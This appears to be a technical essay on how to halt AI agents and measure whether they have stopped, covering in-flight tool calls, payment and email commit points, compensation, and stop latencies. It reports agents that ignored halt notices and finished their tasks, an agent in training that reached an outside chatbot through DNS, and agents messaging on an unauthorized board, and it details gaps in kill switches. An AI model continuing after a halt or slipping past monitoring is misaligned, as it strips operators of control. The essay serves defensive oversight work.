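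The second row applies if a halt cancels current work but leaves retry timers running. If the halt also clears the timers, the fourth row applies, and the server recovers and can answer other callers, possibly including the people trying to check what the agents did.

vLLM sends work to the GPU in steps and may issue up to two steps ahead for one request, and steps already issued run to the end even if the request is cancelled. In the traced runs, cancelled requests used 79–85% of all the computation spent on reading prompts, and between a quarter and a half of that was already on the GPU when the cancellation came. The delay is small. At full capacity the server read roughly 28,000 new prompt tokens a second, so two steps of 8,192 tokens take about 0.6 seconds. Reading a prompt also has no effect outside the machine. During a halt, it would be reasonable to allow a second for the GPU to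 finish and to concentrate on calls that can send emails or move money.

Zhang and Wang had more success with a proxy that attaches a retry to the work already in progress for the same request, so that the server doesn't start again. This failed when the proxy also cancelled work as soon as a caller disconnected, because the retry then had nothing to attach to. They therefore made the proxy wait 10 seconds before cancelling, longer than the 0.25 to 3 seconds callers waited before retrying. With that change, 99.6% of retries attached to existing work, service recovered, and every request from the overload onwards got a response, although some came late.

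The same 10 seconds are a disadvantage in a halt. When a halted runtime closes its connections, no retry will follow, but a proxy like this one would still wait for one. The job that emails statements would send ten more in that time. In the earlier example of a ten-second job on a link with a 50 ms delay each way, the proxy's wait raises the share of halts that come too late to stop the job from about 1% to 100%, because the job always finishes before the proxy acts. If a call passes through three such proxies, and each starts waiting only when the one before it disconnects, the delay grows to 30 seconds.

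The experiments don't show how the proxy behaves when callers disconnect permanently. In the runs with the 10-second wait, a retry or a finished response always arrived before the wait ended, so the proxy never cancelled anything. A halt would rely on the proxy's clean-up code, so an operator should test it separately.

A separate signal for a halt would avoid the conflict. The proxy could wait after a dropped connection, in case the caller returns, but cancel at once on an explicit stop message, which would mean that no retry will follow. Zhang and Wang note that the guidance for the AI SDK, a software library for building AI applications, is similarly to cancel a response only when the user asks to stop, through a dedicated address. MCP's current rules for HTTP don't allow this distinction for ordinary calls, since closing the stream is the only way to cancel one. For tools that send messages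 or spend money, an operator could set the proxy's wait to zero and accept that some retries will have to start again, with an idempotency key to prevent duplicate actions.

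## Dealing with requests that cannot be recalled

A halt cannot cancel a call that has committed, but someone may still be able to undo or limit its effect. How much they can do depends on the kind of effect and how soon they act.

### Four kinds of effect

| Kind | Example | What the operator can still do | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventable | An invoice email in the firm's own outbox | Delete it | Nothing |
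| Reversible | A hold of €1,200 on a customer's card | Release the hold | Almost nothing |
| Compensable | A completed charge of €1,200 | Refund it | Fees, and a customer who went without the money for days |
| Irreversible | A customer list emailed to the wrong person | Ask the person to delete it | The person has read it |

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, call an action fully restorable only if there is a complete record of the earlier state, whoever is acting can restore that state alone, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. The card hold doesn't quite meet the last condition, because the customer may have seen it or had another purchase declined. The line between compensable and irreversible actions is also a matter of judgement. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible if compensation exists but costs too much.

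Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 MCP servers and classed 115 (57%) of the 203 that change anything as irreversible. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, 75 stayed the same, 67 moved to a class that is harder to undo and six moved to one that is easier to undo.

A label for a whole tool, such as "reversible", can also be wrong for a particular call. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that held unsaved drafts and then reopened them. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a rich editor did not come back in any of the three. A runtime should therefore test an undo operation in the same setup before relying on it during a halt.

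### Where payments and emails commit

A card payment can have two commit points. The customer's bank reserves the €1,200 at authorization, and the business takes the money at capture. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, a business can cancel a payment at no cost while it awaits capture. Once the payment has succeeded, the business can only refund it.

A refund does not fully undo a charge. Stripe keeps its original processing fee, so if that fee were 1.5%, the firm would lose €18 on a €1,200 charge. The customer sees the credit about five to ten business days later. If the customer's account has closed, the refund can fail, and the money may take up to 30 days to return to the firm, which then has to find another way to repay the customer. With bank debits, the customer can receive the money twice if the firm issues a refund while the bank is handling a dispute over the same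 payment. Acting quickly still helps, because some refunds issued soon after the charge go through as reversals, which remove the charge from the customer's statement.

Cancelling a payment also deals with a request that is stuck in the network. Stripe rejects any further operation on a cancelled payment, so a delayed capture request fails when it arrives. If the capture arrives first, the payment succeeds and the cancellation fails. The operator can look up which happened. The runtime can cancel the payment only if it already has the payment's ID, which is a good reason to authorize and capture in separate calls.

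The commit point for an email is the "250 OK" reply, which means the email company's server has accepted responsibility for delivery. If the customer's mail server is down, Klensin says, the sending server generally needs to keep trying for at least four to five days. An invoice that the email company accepted on Monday can therefore arrive on Friday, even if the operator halted the agent on Monday afternoon. If a message has several recipients and the server finds that it can deliver to only some of them, it must still reply "OK" and report the failures in a later email, so the runtime's log may show success for a customer who received nothing.

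The commit point also depends on who controls the queue. If the firm runs its own outgoing mail server, an administrator can delete a queued invoice until the customer's mail server accepts it.

### Moving the commit point with a holding period

The runtime can delay the commit point by holding each email in an outbox for a fixed time before submitting it. Suppose the agent queues r emails per second, the holding period is H seconds, and the operator halts the agent D seconds after it queues its first wrong email. By then r × (D − H) wrong emails have gone out, or none if H is at least D.

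For an agent that emails an invoice every two seconds, a halt three minutes after the first mistake gives these results:

| Holding period | Wrong invoices sent | Wrong invoices still in the outbox |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 0 |
| 2 minutes | 30 | 60 |
| 5 minutes | 0 | 90 |

Holding emails in an outbox also delays the correct ones. Five minutes hardly matters for an invoice, but it would be a nuisance for a login code. A halt has to stop the outbox as well as the agent. If the outbox is a separate program that releases emails on a timer, it will otherwise send all 90 after the agent has stopped.

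A card authorization allows a much longer hold. Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method* lists a limit of seven days for most online card payments, but only 4 days and 18 hours for Visa payments that the merchant initiates, which probably include a billing agent's charges to stored cards. Meanwhile the customer can't spend the reserved money. Some payment methods, such as iDEAL, don't support holds at all.

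If nobody captures an authorized payment before the hold expires, the customer pays nothing, so a halted agent's unfinished charges lapse. Stripe's automatic delayed capture, an option in private preview, instead takes the money without a further call, either about six hours before the authorization expires or after a delay that the business sets. A halt that only blocks new calls would not stop this charge. A hold that requires a further call to commit is safer for an agent that someone may need to halt.

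### Sagas and a half-finished booking

Many tasks need calls to several services, and each call commits separately. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) addressed a related problem in databases, where long transactions held resources that shorter ones were waiting for. They proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, and letting other transactions run in between. The database system guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions run to amend the partial execution.

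Suppose the firm has an agent that books business trips, and the operator halts it after the second of three steps.

| Step | State at the halt | Compensating action | Cost of compensating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight, €300 | Booked | Cancel the flight | €60, which the airline keeps |
| Hotel, €240 | Booked | Cancel the room | Nothing until 18:00 tomorrow, then €240 |
| Hire car, €90 | Not dispatched | None needed | Nothing |

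A saga can end in two ways. The agent can complete it by booking the car, or undo it by cancelling the room and the flight for €60. Both require new calls, which a strict halt forbids, so the traveller is left with a flight and a room but no car. Waiting costs nothing until 18:00 tomorrow, when the cancellation cost rises to €300.

Sagas compensate because a step has failed, but a halt doesn't show that anything is wrong with the trip. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for software designers, describes a customer who has booked three flights but can't get a room at the chosen hotel. The guide recommends offering a different hotel rather than cancelling the flights, and leaves the choice to the customer. Whoever halted the booking agent may likewise want to keep the trip and book the car by hand.

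If the hotel request is still in flight at the halt, a cancellation could arrive before the booking does, so someone must first find out whether the booking exists. Other steps may also depend on the step being undone. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a recovery controller that restricts compensation of a step while anything that depends on it exists or is pending.

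Microsoft's guide warns that compensation can fail partway. It advises recording its progress and making each step safe to repeat, which an idempotency key can help with. It also warns that restoring the original state can overwrite other people's changes. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file, a second writer changed it, and a recovery program then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased the second writer's work in all eight cases. A program that merged the two sets of changes kept that work in the four cases where the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged in the four where they were on the same line. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a check against that state would have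 passed.

These cases suggest that a cleanup program should check for later changes before it restores anything. They were small and hand-picked, and the writers took turns, so they don't show how often cleanup destroys work in practice.

### Atomix and the gating of irreversible calls

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, combine compensation with holding. Their runtime groups an agent's calls into transactions, and each tool has an adapter that declares what kind of effect it produces. A booking like the one above, with a confirmation email at the end, would run as follows:

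1. The agent books the flight, the room and the car. Atomix makes these calls immediately, because it can cancel the bookings later.
2. The agent sends the confirmation email. Atomix holds it and tells the agent that the email is queued.
3. Once every call in the transaction has returned or been cancelled, the program coordinating the agents seals the transaction, so that nothing more can join it.
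4. Atomix waits until no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive.
5. It then commits the transaction and releases the email. If a step has failed, it aborts instead, discarding the email and cancelling the bookings in reverse order of dependency.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on simulated retail tasks, with a 30% chance of a fault in each call. Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly (57%), compared with 0–7% for six alternatives. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the calls did about as well, with 16 of 30.

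The difference was clearer for emails that should never have gone out. Each method was tested on 500 cases in which something invalidated the email before the transaction could commit.

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Saga with compensation only | 400 |
| Checkpoint and replay | 200 |
| No protection | 500 |
| Atomix with the email tool wrongly classified | 300 |

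Two other methods that held the email until the end also sent none, so holding the email explains the result more than the rest of Atomix's design does. The last row shows how much the result depends on labeling each tool correctly.

Atomix is a prototype that runs in a single process, and it controls only the calls that pass through its adapters. It also can't release two irreversible calls as a unit. If the first email goes out and the second keeps failing, Atomix can only record which one was sent.

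The email test covered five causes of failure, none of which was an operator's halt. If a halt triggered an abort, Atomix would discard the held email without making a new call, as the operator wants. But it would also send cancellations to the airline and the hotel, which would violate a strict halt.

### Whether a halted runtime may clean up

The simplest halt makes no exceptions, even for cleanup. The operator may have stopped the agent because it was misreading its data, and a cleanup based on the same data could be wrong too. A general exception for cleanup would also be hard to limit, since a model could describe almost any action as cleanup. A cleanup call can also time out like any other, which leaves the operator with one more unknown outcome.

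A strict halt can leave a customer charged for an order that was never placed, or with a hotel booking that will soon stop being free to cancel. If halting often causes such damage, operators may hesitate to use it.

The halted model shouldn't work out the cleanup. *SagaLLM* (2025) describes a system that runs compensating transactions when an agent's operations fail. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes it for prompting a language model to find the compensating call and its inputs, which the model may get wrong. During a halt, this would also require sending new requests to the model. Microsoft's guide instead describes storing the compensating action as each step succeeds. The runtime could do the same and have a fixed list ready when the halt comes.

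Someone still has to decide who may carry out the list.

| Arrangement | What performs the cleanup | Likely speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preauthorized cleanup | The halted runtime | Seconds | Whatever went wrong with the agent may also affect the cleanup |
| Human approval | The runtime or a person, after each approval | Minutes to days | Nobody may answer in time |
| Separate recovery process | Another program with its own credentials | Seconds to minutes | It needs a complete log and a halt of its own |

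*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes *preauthorized cleanup*, in which a rule that permits an action also permits a compensating action if the condition for the original no longer holds. This is safest when the service limits what the compensating action can do. For example, Stripe sends refunds only to the original payment method and never for more than the original charge, so a runtime that could only issue refunds couldn't send money to anyone who hadn't paid, though it could still refund customers who owed the money.

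*Human approval* fits *Agent libOS* (2026), which never compensates automatically and treats any compensation as a new operation that needs its own authorization. The person approving also needs to know what the cleanup won't fix. The interface in *Task-State Governance* (2026) previews which steps a rollback would restore and marks the effects that it can't compensate automatically. But Zhu and colleagues point out that an operator may not respond before the deadline, so a request to approve the hotel cancellation should show that cancelling becomes expensive at 18:00 tomorrow.

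A *separate recovery process* can run after the operator has killed the runtime. It needs its own credentials, because an operator who revokes the agent's access when halting it also prevents it from releasing its card holds. Researchers seem to have rarely studied this case. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 offered any rollback mechanism, and none measured how well an agent could undo a tool's effects after the agent's authority had lapsed.

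The recovery process may not need a language model. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, a planner and three simpler rule-based policies each brought 28 of 37 interrupted tasks to a confirmed, safe completion. In separate tests, language models succeeded in 30 of 58 with the planner's advice and 9 of 58 without it. The planner had a complete model of how each service might behave, which a real recovery process would lack, so the absolute rates are probably optimistic.

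Combining the three arrangements seems best. A separate program could delete held emails and release card holds immediately, since this only prevents an email or a charge, and then report what it did. It would leave refunds, and cancellations that cost money, to a person. Waghmare and Sufi suggest a similar policy for agents' ordinary actions, in which an agent may take restorable actions and report them afterwards, but needs approval or an agreed budget for compensable ones.

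The classification should apply to the cleanup action, which can be harder to undo than the original action. An agent can cancel a flight booking, but this gives up the seat, and the same fare may be gone an hour later.

### Calls that returned but left something acting

A call can return long before its main effect takes place. Suppose that on Monday the billing agent authorizes a €1,200 payment with automatic delayed capture set to three days. Stripe replies at once and the runtime closes the call. If the operator halts the agent on Tuesday, there is no call in flight to cancel, and Stripe still takes the money on Thursday.

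The list of open calls won't show this payment. The runtime therefore needs a second list, of effects that are still to come, with the time at which each will next act and the call that would revoke it. At a halt at 14:00 on Tuesday, it might look like this:

| What the agent left behind | When it next acts | How to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A payment reminder scheduled with the email company | Today, 17:00 | Delete it, if the company allows this |
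| A card payment with delayed capture | Thursday | Cancel the payment |
| A €4,000 bank transfer to a supplier | Friday | Revoke it, if the bank allows this |
| A weekly job on the firm's computer that emails overdue notices | Monday, 9:00 | Disable the job |

The runtime may not have a record of everything the agent scheduled. If the agent set up a weekly job with a shell command, for example, the log shows only a command that succeeded. Someone should also search the firm's machines, and each service the agent could reach, for scheduled items created under the agent's credentials.

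Revoking a scheduled item takes a new call and can cause harm. For example, if the €4,000 payment is revoked, the supplier may still be owed the money and may charge a late fee. The times in the list show how long a person has to decide, and in this case only the reminder is urgent.

An opinion piece in Gulf News recommends checking whether scheduled work is still active before restarting an agent. It also cites guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may need to restrict network access as well as stop the agent's processes. Disconnecting the firm's computer from the network would keep the weekly job from sending its emails. It wouldn't affect the bank transfer, which needs no connection to the firm, and the recovery program could no longer revoke the transfer from that computer. If the transfer stays in place and the resumed agent has no record of it,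 the agent may pay the supplier again.

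## Deciding which states count as stopped

Suppose an operator halts the billing agent at 14:00 on Tuesday, and the runtime sends no further calls. The job that emails annual statements detects its cancellation request at 14:04 and ends. A card payment that the agent authorized on Monday is still due for automatic capture on Thursday. Whether the agent has stopped by 14:05 depends on the standard the operator applies.

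| Standard | When this halt meets it | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| No new calls | Tuesday, 14:00 | The runtime's own log |
| No work still executing | Tuesday, 14:04 | Process lists and tool servers |
| No further effects | Thursday, after the capture, or as soon as someone cancels the payment | Every service that could still act for the agent |

### The case for each standard

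*No new calls* is the easiest standard to check, because the runtime sees every call it dispatches. It is also the fairest way to compare models, since a model controls what it requests but not how fast an email service processes the request.

However, the result depends on how the agent divides its work into calls. Suppose one agent emails 2,000 statements through 2,000 separate calls, another uses a single call, and the operator halts both after 600 emails. Neither sends a new call, so both meet the standard immediately. The first agent's customers get no more statements, but the second agent's call may still email the other 1,400.

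The standard *no work still executing* is closer to what people usually mean by stopping. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organization checks that an agent can no longer access systems and is no longer doing anything. The standard covers background commands and jobs on remote servers. But nothing is executing while a request crosses the network, a retry timer runs down or a scheduled payment waits for Thursday, so someone who looked for running work at 14:05 would find none.

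Operators want a halt to mean *no further effects*, which is the hardest standard to verify because outside services hold the evidence. The standard also needs a boundary, since the consequences of a call can go on indefinitely. For example, a customer who receives a wrong invoice may pay it a month later. One workable boundary is the commit point, so that each effect counts once, when it commits. An email that the email company accepted on Monday is then not a further effect, even if it arrives on Friday. Thursday's payment capture does count, because the money hasn't moved yet.

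A measure of halting should use "no further effects" as its main standard. The time of the last new call is also worth reporting, since that is the part the model and the runtime control directly.

### What existing measures count

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, June 2026) counted an agent as stopped if it issued no further commands after a halt. The agent's task was to check a server's disk, memory, load and busiest processes, then write a summary. After the first or second command, the test program inserted a halt notice, either at the end of the command's output or as a message in the conversation. Later tests repeated the experiment with another company's model and then used simulated tools.

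| Test | Models | Runs that stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Notice in the command's output | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 20 |
| Notice in the conversation | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 20 |
| Repeat, notice in the command's output | GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 20 |
| Repeat, notice in the command's output | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 of 20 |
| Simulated tools, model decides whether to stop | Six models | 28 of 120 |
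| Simulated tools, harness ends the loop | Six models | 120 of 120 |

In the first two tests the agents ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was roughly the rest of the task. None of them mentioned the notice when it came in the command's output, while all 20 mentioned it when it came in the conversation but finished the job anyway. With no halt, Gemini completed the task in all ten runs, so its 16 early stops were responses to the notice. Most of these models were old by mid-2026, so the rates are weak evidence about newer ones.

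The 120 of 120 result follows from the design, because the harness searches each tool result for the halt notice and ends the loop when it finds one, so the model never gets another turn. When stopping was left to the models, they took 195 further actions in the same task.

All of these scores use the "no new calls" standard. In the server tests, the commands only read information, and the notice arrived with the output of a command that had already finished. No call was in flight, so the other two standards would have given the same scores. This design is a sensible way to isolate the model's choice, but it doesn't test what happens to a payment still in progress. The harness's stop also relies on finished results, so a notice that arrives with the output of a half-hour job comes too late to affect that job.

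The score also conflicts slightly with Munirathinam's own rules for the halt notice, under which an agent should complete the smallest step needed to leave things in a safe state. An agent that ran one more command to finish replacing a half-written file would be following those rules but would still count as not stopped.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act has similar wording. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to let human overseers interrupt the system, through a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". The billing agent is probably not high-risk under the Act, but the wording is a useful comparison because it covers the state the system ends up in, which a count of further commands leaves out.

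The Act doesn't define a safe state, and being safe is different from having stopped. A runtime that stops halfway through rewriting the customer list leaves 1,100 customers where there should be 2,000, while a query that is still preparing a sales report may be perfectly safe. It seems best to record safety and stopping separately. If a measure counted "safe" as "stopped", an operator could describe an agent as halted while it was still working, because the work looked harmless.

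A third approach counts a job as stopped when it no longer receives model output. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it. According to ETV Bharat's *Explained* (2026), each job sends its ID with every request for model output. Before answering, the inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room that the job may continue. After a stop order, the check fails. The job's own code keeps running, but it gets no more output from the model.

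Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI chose the inference layer for the stop because research teams write their own job code and change it often, which makes that code a poor place for critical protections. The stop therefore doesn't depend on the program it is meant to stop. Control Room also fails closed, so if it goes down, the engines refuse every request until it recovers, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*.

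A job can still make new tool calls after the model stops producing output. Cached permissions delay the stop, so a job might get one last reply from the model 34 seconds after the stop order. If that reply requests ten invoices, the job's code can dispatch all ten afterwards unless something else stops it. A retry timer in the job's code can also make calls without the model. OpenAI describes the 35 seconds as the longest time until "further progress is no longer possible". That is true of the model, but a tool call already under way can still make progress.

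The 35 seconds also start only when Control Room receives the order. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* notes that OpenAI hasn't published how long the order takes to arrive after someone detects a problem, and that nobody independent has checked the figures. That delay can be much longer than the shutdown itself. In September 2026, a monitoring system at OpenAI raised an alert about an agent in training that had contacted an outside chatbot. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours because of confusion over whether it should stop.

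### Why requests in transit belong in the measure

Computer scientists define precisely when work spread over several machines has ended. In the standard model, each process is either active or passive. An active process can send messages and can become passive at any time. A passive process sends nothing, and only an incoming message can make it active again. The computation has terminated when every process is passive and no message is in transit, because nothing within the computation can then restart it.

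The condition that no messages are in transit is necessary even for an observer who can see every machine at once. Suppose one tool server makes PDF invoices and sends each to a second server, which emails it. The PDF server sends its last file, which takes 50 ms to arrive, and becomes idle. An observer who inspected both servers 20 ms after the file was sent would find both idle, but the second server would still email the invoice once the file arrived.

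An agent's work hasn't ended if a payment request is still in transit, even when the runtime and every tool server are idle. A measure that leaves out requests in transit can therefore report a complete stop just before one of them takes effect.

One way to detect such messages is to count them. If the PDF server has sent 40 files and the email server has received 39, one is still on its way. A real observer can't check every program at the same instant, so a single round of counts can be misleading. The observer can instead check every program twice, starting the second round after the first has finished. Everything has ended if every program was idle both times, the total sent equals the total received, and neither total changed between rounds.

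Another way is to delay each reply until all the work behind it has ended. In an algorithm that Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published in 1980, a program sends its final acknowledgement to the program that gave it work only when it is idle and has received acknowledgements for everything it sent. A tool server built this way wouldn't report a call as ended while a request it had passed to another program was still open, so one accurate reply would confirm that the whole chain had ended.

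When agents can message each other, an operator who halts them one at a time might find each one idle, only for a message from another to restart it. The operator can avoid this by blocking new work in every runtime before checking whether the agents are idle. Even agents that are supposed to work in isolation may communicate. According to Homeland Security Newswire, about 1,200 such OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized message board in July 2026.

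Tool calls depart from the standard model in three ways. The first is that a program with a retry timer can become active without receiving a message. The measure can treat the timer as a message the program sends itself, which arrives when the timer fires. Thursday's capture is then a message in transit until Thursday, or until someone cancels it.

The network can also lose a request. The total sent will then always exceed the total received, and the runtime can't tell from the counts whether the request was lost or is just very slow. An outside email company won't normally take part in another system's counting at all. In both cases the runtime can't confirm that the work has ended, so it needs a category for such calls.

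### A verdict for each state

In the table, a call is *stopped* if the evidence shows both what it did and that it can have no further effect. It is *running* if work is under way or due to start. Otherwise, it is *unknown*.

| State of the call | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never dispatched | Stopped, once the runtime has deleted it | Nothing outside the runtime has received it |
| Waiting to retry | Running | A timer will send it again |
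| Cancellation sent | Unknown | The request may be lost or may arrive after the commit |
| Cancellation acknowledged | Unknown, or running if the server still reports work | The server has the request but may not have acted on it |
| Labelled "cancelled" | Unknown, unless the label reliably follows the end of the work and a log shows what the call did | Some servers apply the label while the tool is still running |
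| Abandoned by the caller | Unknown | The caller stopped waiting, which doesn't end the work |
| Exit confirmed | Stopped, if the process left no request open elsewhere and its effects are known | No code remains that could act |
| Completed before the halt | Stopped | The effect came before the order |
| Completed after the halt | Stopped from that moment, with a late effect if it changed anything | It can do nothing more, but the halt didn't prevent it |
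| Read-only work still running | Running | It uses resources, and a read can send information out |
| Unknown outcome | Unknown | The effect may already exist, may still come or may never come |
| Compensated | The same as before the compensation | The refund is a new call, and the original charge still happened |

Deleting a retry timer doesn't by itself stop the call. If the first attempt timed out, it may still be on its way, so deleting the timer changes the call's status from running to unknown. An email that was never approved is simpler to classify, because there was no earlier attempt to send it.

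A confirmed exit is good evidence that the PDF command has stopped, because its effects are all files on the firm's disk. It is weaker evidence for a script that sends requests to an outside service. Suppose such a script submits an invoice and SIGKILL ends it 20 ms later, at 14:00:04. The runtime correctly confirms that no process remains, and the email company accepts the invoice 30 ms later. The runtime should therefore check whether a process had an unanswered request when it died. If it did, the runtime should give that request its own verdict and leave the script's call as unknown until someone establishes the outcome.

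Some calls that the runtime lists as open at the halt have already committed, and only their responses are outstanding. Separating these from late effects requires the commit time from a tool-side log, whose clock may disagree with the runtime's. If the log puts the commit half a second before the halt, but its clock could be a full second slow, the call may have committed after the halt. It is safer to record this as a possible late effect than to assume the call committed before the halt.

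A call that completes after the halt counts as stopped, even though the invoice went out after the operator ordered the stop, because at 14:05 the operator needs to know what can still happen and this call can have no further effect. Labeling it "running" would send someone to look for work that no longer exists. It would be worse to label it "stopped" without recording the late effect, because a runtime that let every open call finish would then appear to have halted perfectly.

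Read-only work is the hardest case in the table to decide, because a query that only reads the sales figures could meet a strict reading of "no further effects" while it is still running. A read-only call should nevertheless count as running until it ends, since a tool's label is weak evidence that it has no effect. A web search, for example, sends its search terms to another company, and those terms could include a customer's name. In the September incident at OpenAI, the agent reached the outside chatbot through the domain name system, which normally just looks up website addresses, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. An operator with limited time can still reasonably deal with the payments first.

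Compensation doesn't change the original verdict, because otherwise a runtime could improve its record by acting after the halt. If the €1,200 charge went through three seconds after the halt order and a person refunded it an hour later, the charge remains a late effect and the refund is a separate, authorized action. If nobody knows whether the charge went through, issuing a refund doesn't resolve the uncertainty. The refund may fail because there is no charge yet, and a delayed request could then go through.

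### Keeping unknown calls separate

Counting unknown calls as stopped would give runtime designers a reason to collect less evidence. Suppose two runtimes each have ten open calls at a halt. The first keeps its connections open and records that seven calls have stopped and three are still running. The second closes every connection, so the states of all ten calls are unknown. Under this rule, the second runtime would be credited with ten stopped calls and the first with only seven.

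Wrongly reporting a call as stopped also does more harm than reporting a stopped call as unknown. In the first case, nobody looks for the payment, and the resumed agent may send it again. In the second, someone spends a few minutes searching the payment company's records. That balance would change if searches were very expensive, but it would then make sense to choose which unknown calls to investigate and leave the rest labelled unknown.

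Unknown calls should be kept separate from running calls because the two require different responses. Someone needs to stop a running call, and there is usually a process, task or timer to target. With an unknown call, there may be nothing left to stop, so the useful step is to search for its effect. Treating unknown calls as running would avoid falsely suggesting that they had stopped, but it could also make a missing log look like a tool's failure to respond to cancellation.

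Estimated probabilities could help an operator decide which unknown calls to check first, but they are a poor basis for deciding that those calls have stopped. For example, a runtime might count each unknown call as 0.98 of a stopped call because 98% of similar calls have stopped by this point. That figure would come from ordinary days, whereas operators often halt agents when something has gone wrong. An overloaded server may both prompt the halt and delay the calls. Delays before late commits can also vary so much that a long silence is little evidence that a particular call has stopped.

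### Outside systems and calls that never resolve

One objection is that this measure penalizes the agent for systems it doesn't control. If the model obeys at once but the email company takes a minute to process a request, it seems wrong to lower the agent's score.

That is a good objection if the score is meant to describe the model. A test of whether a model will stop should use the "no new calls" criterion, as Munirathinam did, or give every model the same simulated tools, so that slow services affect all of them equally.

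But the operator runs a whole installation of model, runtime, tools and outside services, and its customers receive the late invoices whoever caused the delay. Much of the delay also results from choices the firm or the agent made. The firm could have held emails in an outbox for five minutes, and the agent could have sent the statements in batches of 100. If a tool can't be stopped once it starts, the firm should know that before giving it to an agent. The measure can include both the model's behaviour and the installation's state, which shows where a delay arose.

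A second objection, that some calls would stay unresolved forever, is correct. If a tool server crashed and lost its log after passing on a request, and the service behind it kept no searchable record, no later message or search would show what happened. A firm that required every call to reach "stopped" before it closed an incident might never close one.

A measure can still produce a result, because it reports each call's state at a stated deadline. If the state is unknown then, the report lists it as "unknown". The firm can later decide that further investigation isn't worth the cost and have a named person accept the remaining risk. That closes the investigation, but the verdict stays "unknown" because the decision adds no evidence about the call.

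The objection does identify a practical problem. If every halt leaves the same few unknown calls from a badly documented service, people will get used to ignoring them and may overlook one that matters. Listing the amount of money or the number of recipients at stake would help, since an unresolved €1,200 charge deserves more attention than an unresolved request for a weather forecast. The better remedy is to change the tool so that its calls stop being unknown after a fixed time.

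### When an expiry settles an unknown call

A server-enforced expiry, such as the 60-second deadline described earlier, can do this. Suppose the runtime sends a charge at 13:59:50 that expires at 14:00:50, and the operator halts the agent at 14:00:03, before any response arrives.

Three conditions have to hold for the expiry to settle the call:

- The service that commits the effect must enforce the expiry. If only the tool server checks it, the server might pass the request on at 14:00:49, and the network between the server and the payment company could delay it for an hour.
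- The check must be part of the commit. A service that checks at 14:00:49.9 and then takes 200 ms to commit will act after the expiry. If the check has to come earlier, the operator must add the longest possible time between the check and the commit.
- The expiry must cover retries. If an internal retry starts with a fresh minute, the original limit means nothing.

Once the expiry has passed, with an allowance for clock error, the call can have no further effect. The charge may already have committed, though, so the call counts as unknown until the operator has waited out the longest lag in the payment service's records and searched them. If the search finds no charge, the call stopped without an effect. If it finds one, the commit time shows whether it was a late effect.

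A client's timeout or the expiry of an idempotency key doesn't show that the work has stopped. When a server deletes an old task record, it removes evidence about the work without ending it. The expiry of a card hold does show that a delayed capture can no longer go through, if the payment company rejects captures after that time, but the operator may have to wait a week for it.

A long job can run on permissions that expire unless renewed, just as Control Room does not let engines continue without authorization. Suppose the statement job needs fresh permission every ten seconds and must stop if it gets none. After a halt, the runtime stops renewing the permission, and the job, which submits one statement per second, submits at most ten more. It stops even if the runtime has crashed or the cancellation request never arrives. However, a network fault lasting more than ten seconds would also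 interrupt the job when nobody had ordered a halt, so the job would need a reliable record of which customers already had their statements.

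## Scoring a halt, with a worked example

Suppose the billing agent's runtime accepts a halt at 0 s with seven calls on its list, and someone reconstructs the events from complete logs after everything has ended. The calls and times are invented.

| Call | What it is | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | A queued write to the customer database | The runtime drops it |
| B | A local command | It changes nothing after the halt, and the runtime confirms its exit at 2 s |
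| C | A read-only query on a remote server | The server ignores the cancellation request, and the query ends at 140 s |
| D | A card payment | It committed at −1 s, but the response is still missing |
| E | A request to send an email | No reply arrives, and the email provider sends the message at 12 s |
| F | An export to shared storage | The server marks it "cancelled" at 0.3 s, but it writes a file every second until 95 s |
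| G | A hotel booking | The first attempt failed before the halt without booking anything; a client library retries at 4 s, and the booking commits at 5 s |

The runtime reports "stopped" at 2 s, when B exits, because its rule covers only the model and local processes.

### Three stop latencies

Stop latency is the time from accepting a halt to meeting a stated condition. This halt has three stop latencies, one for each standard in the previous section.

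| Condition | Relevant events after the halt | Stop latency |
|---|---|---|
| No new calls | G's retry at 4 s | 4 s |
| No further effects | G at 5 s, E at 12 s, F's last file at 95 s | 95 s |
| No work still executing | B ends at 2 s, G at 5 s, E at 12 s, F at 95 s and C at 140 s | 140 s |

Each latency is the latest time in its row, and the runtime's report came before all three. The 95 s figure can be known only in hindsight, because the query was still running at 95 s and nobody could be sure it was as harmless as labeled until its log was complete.

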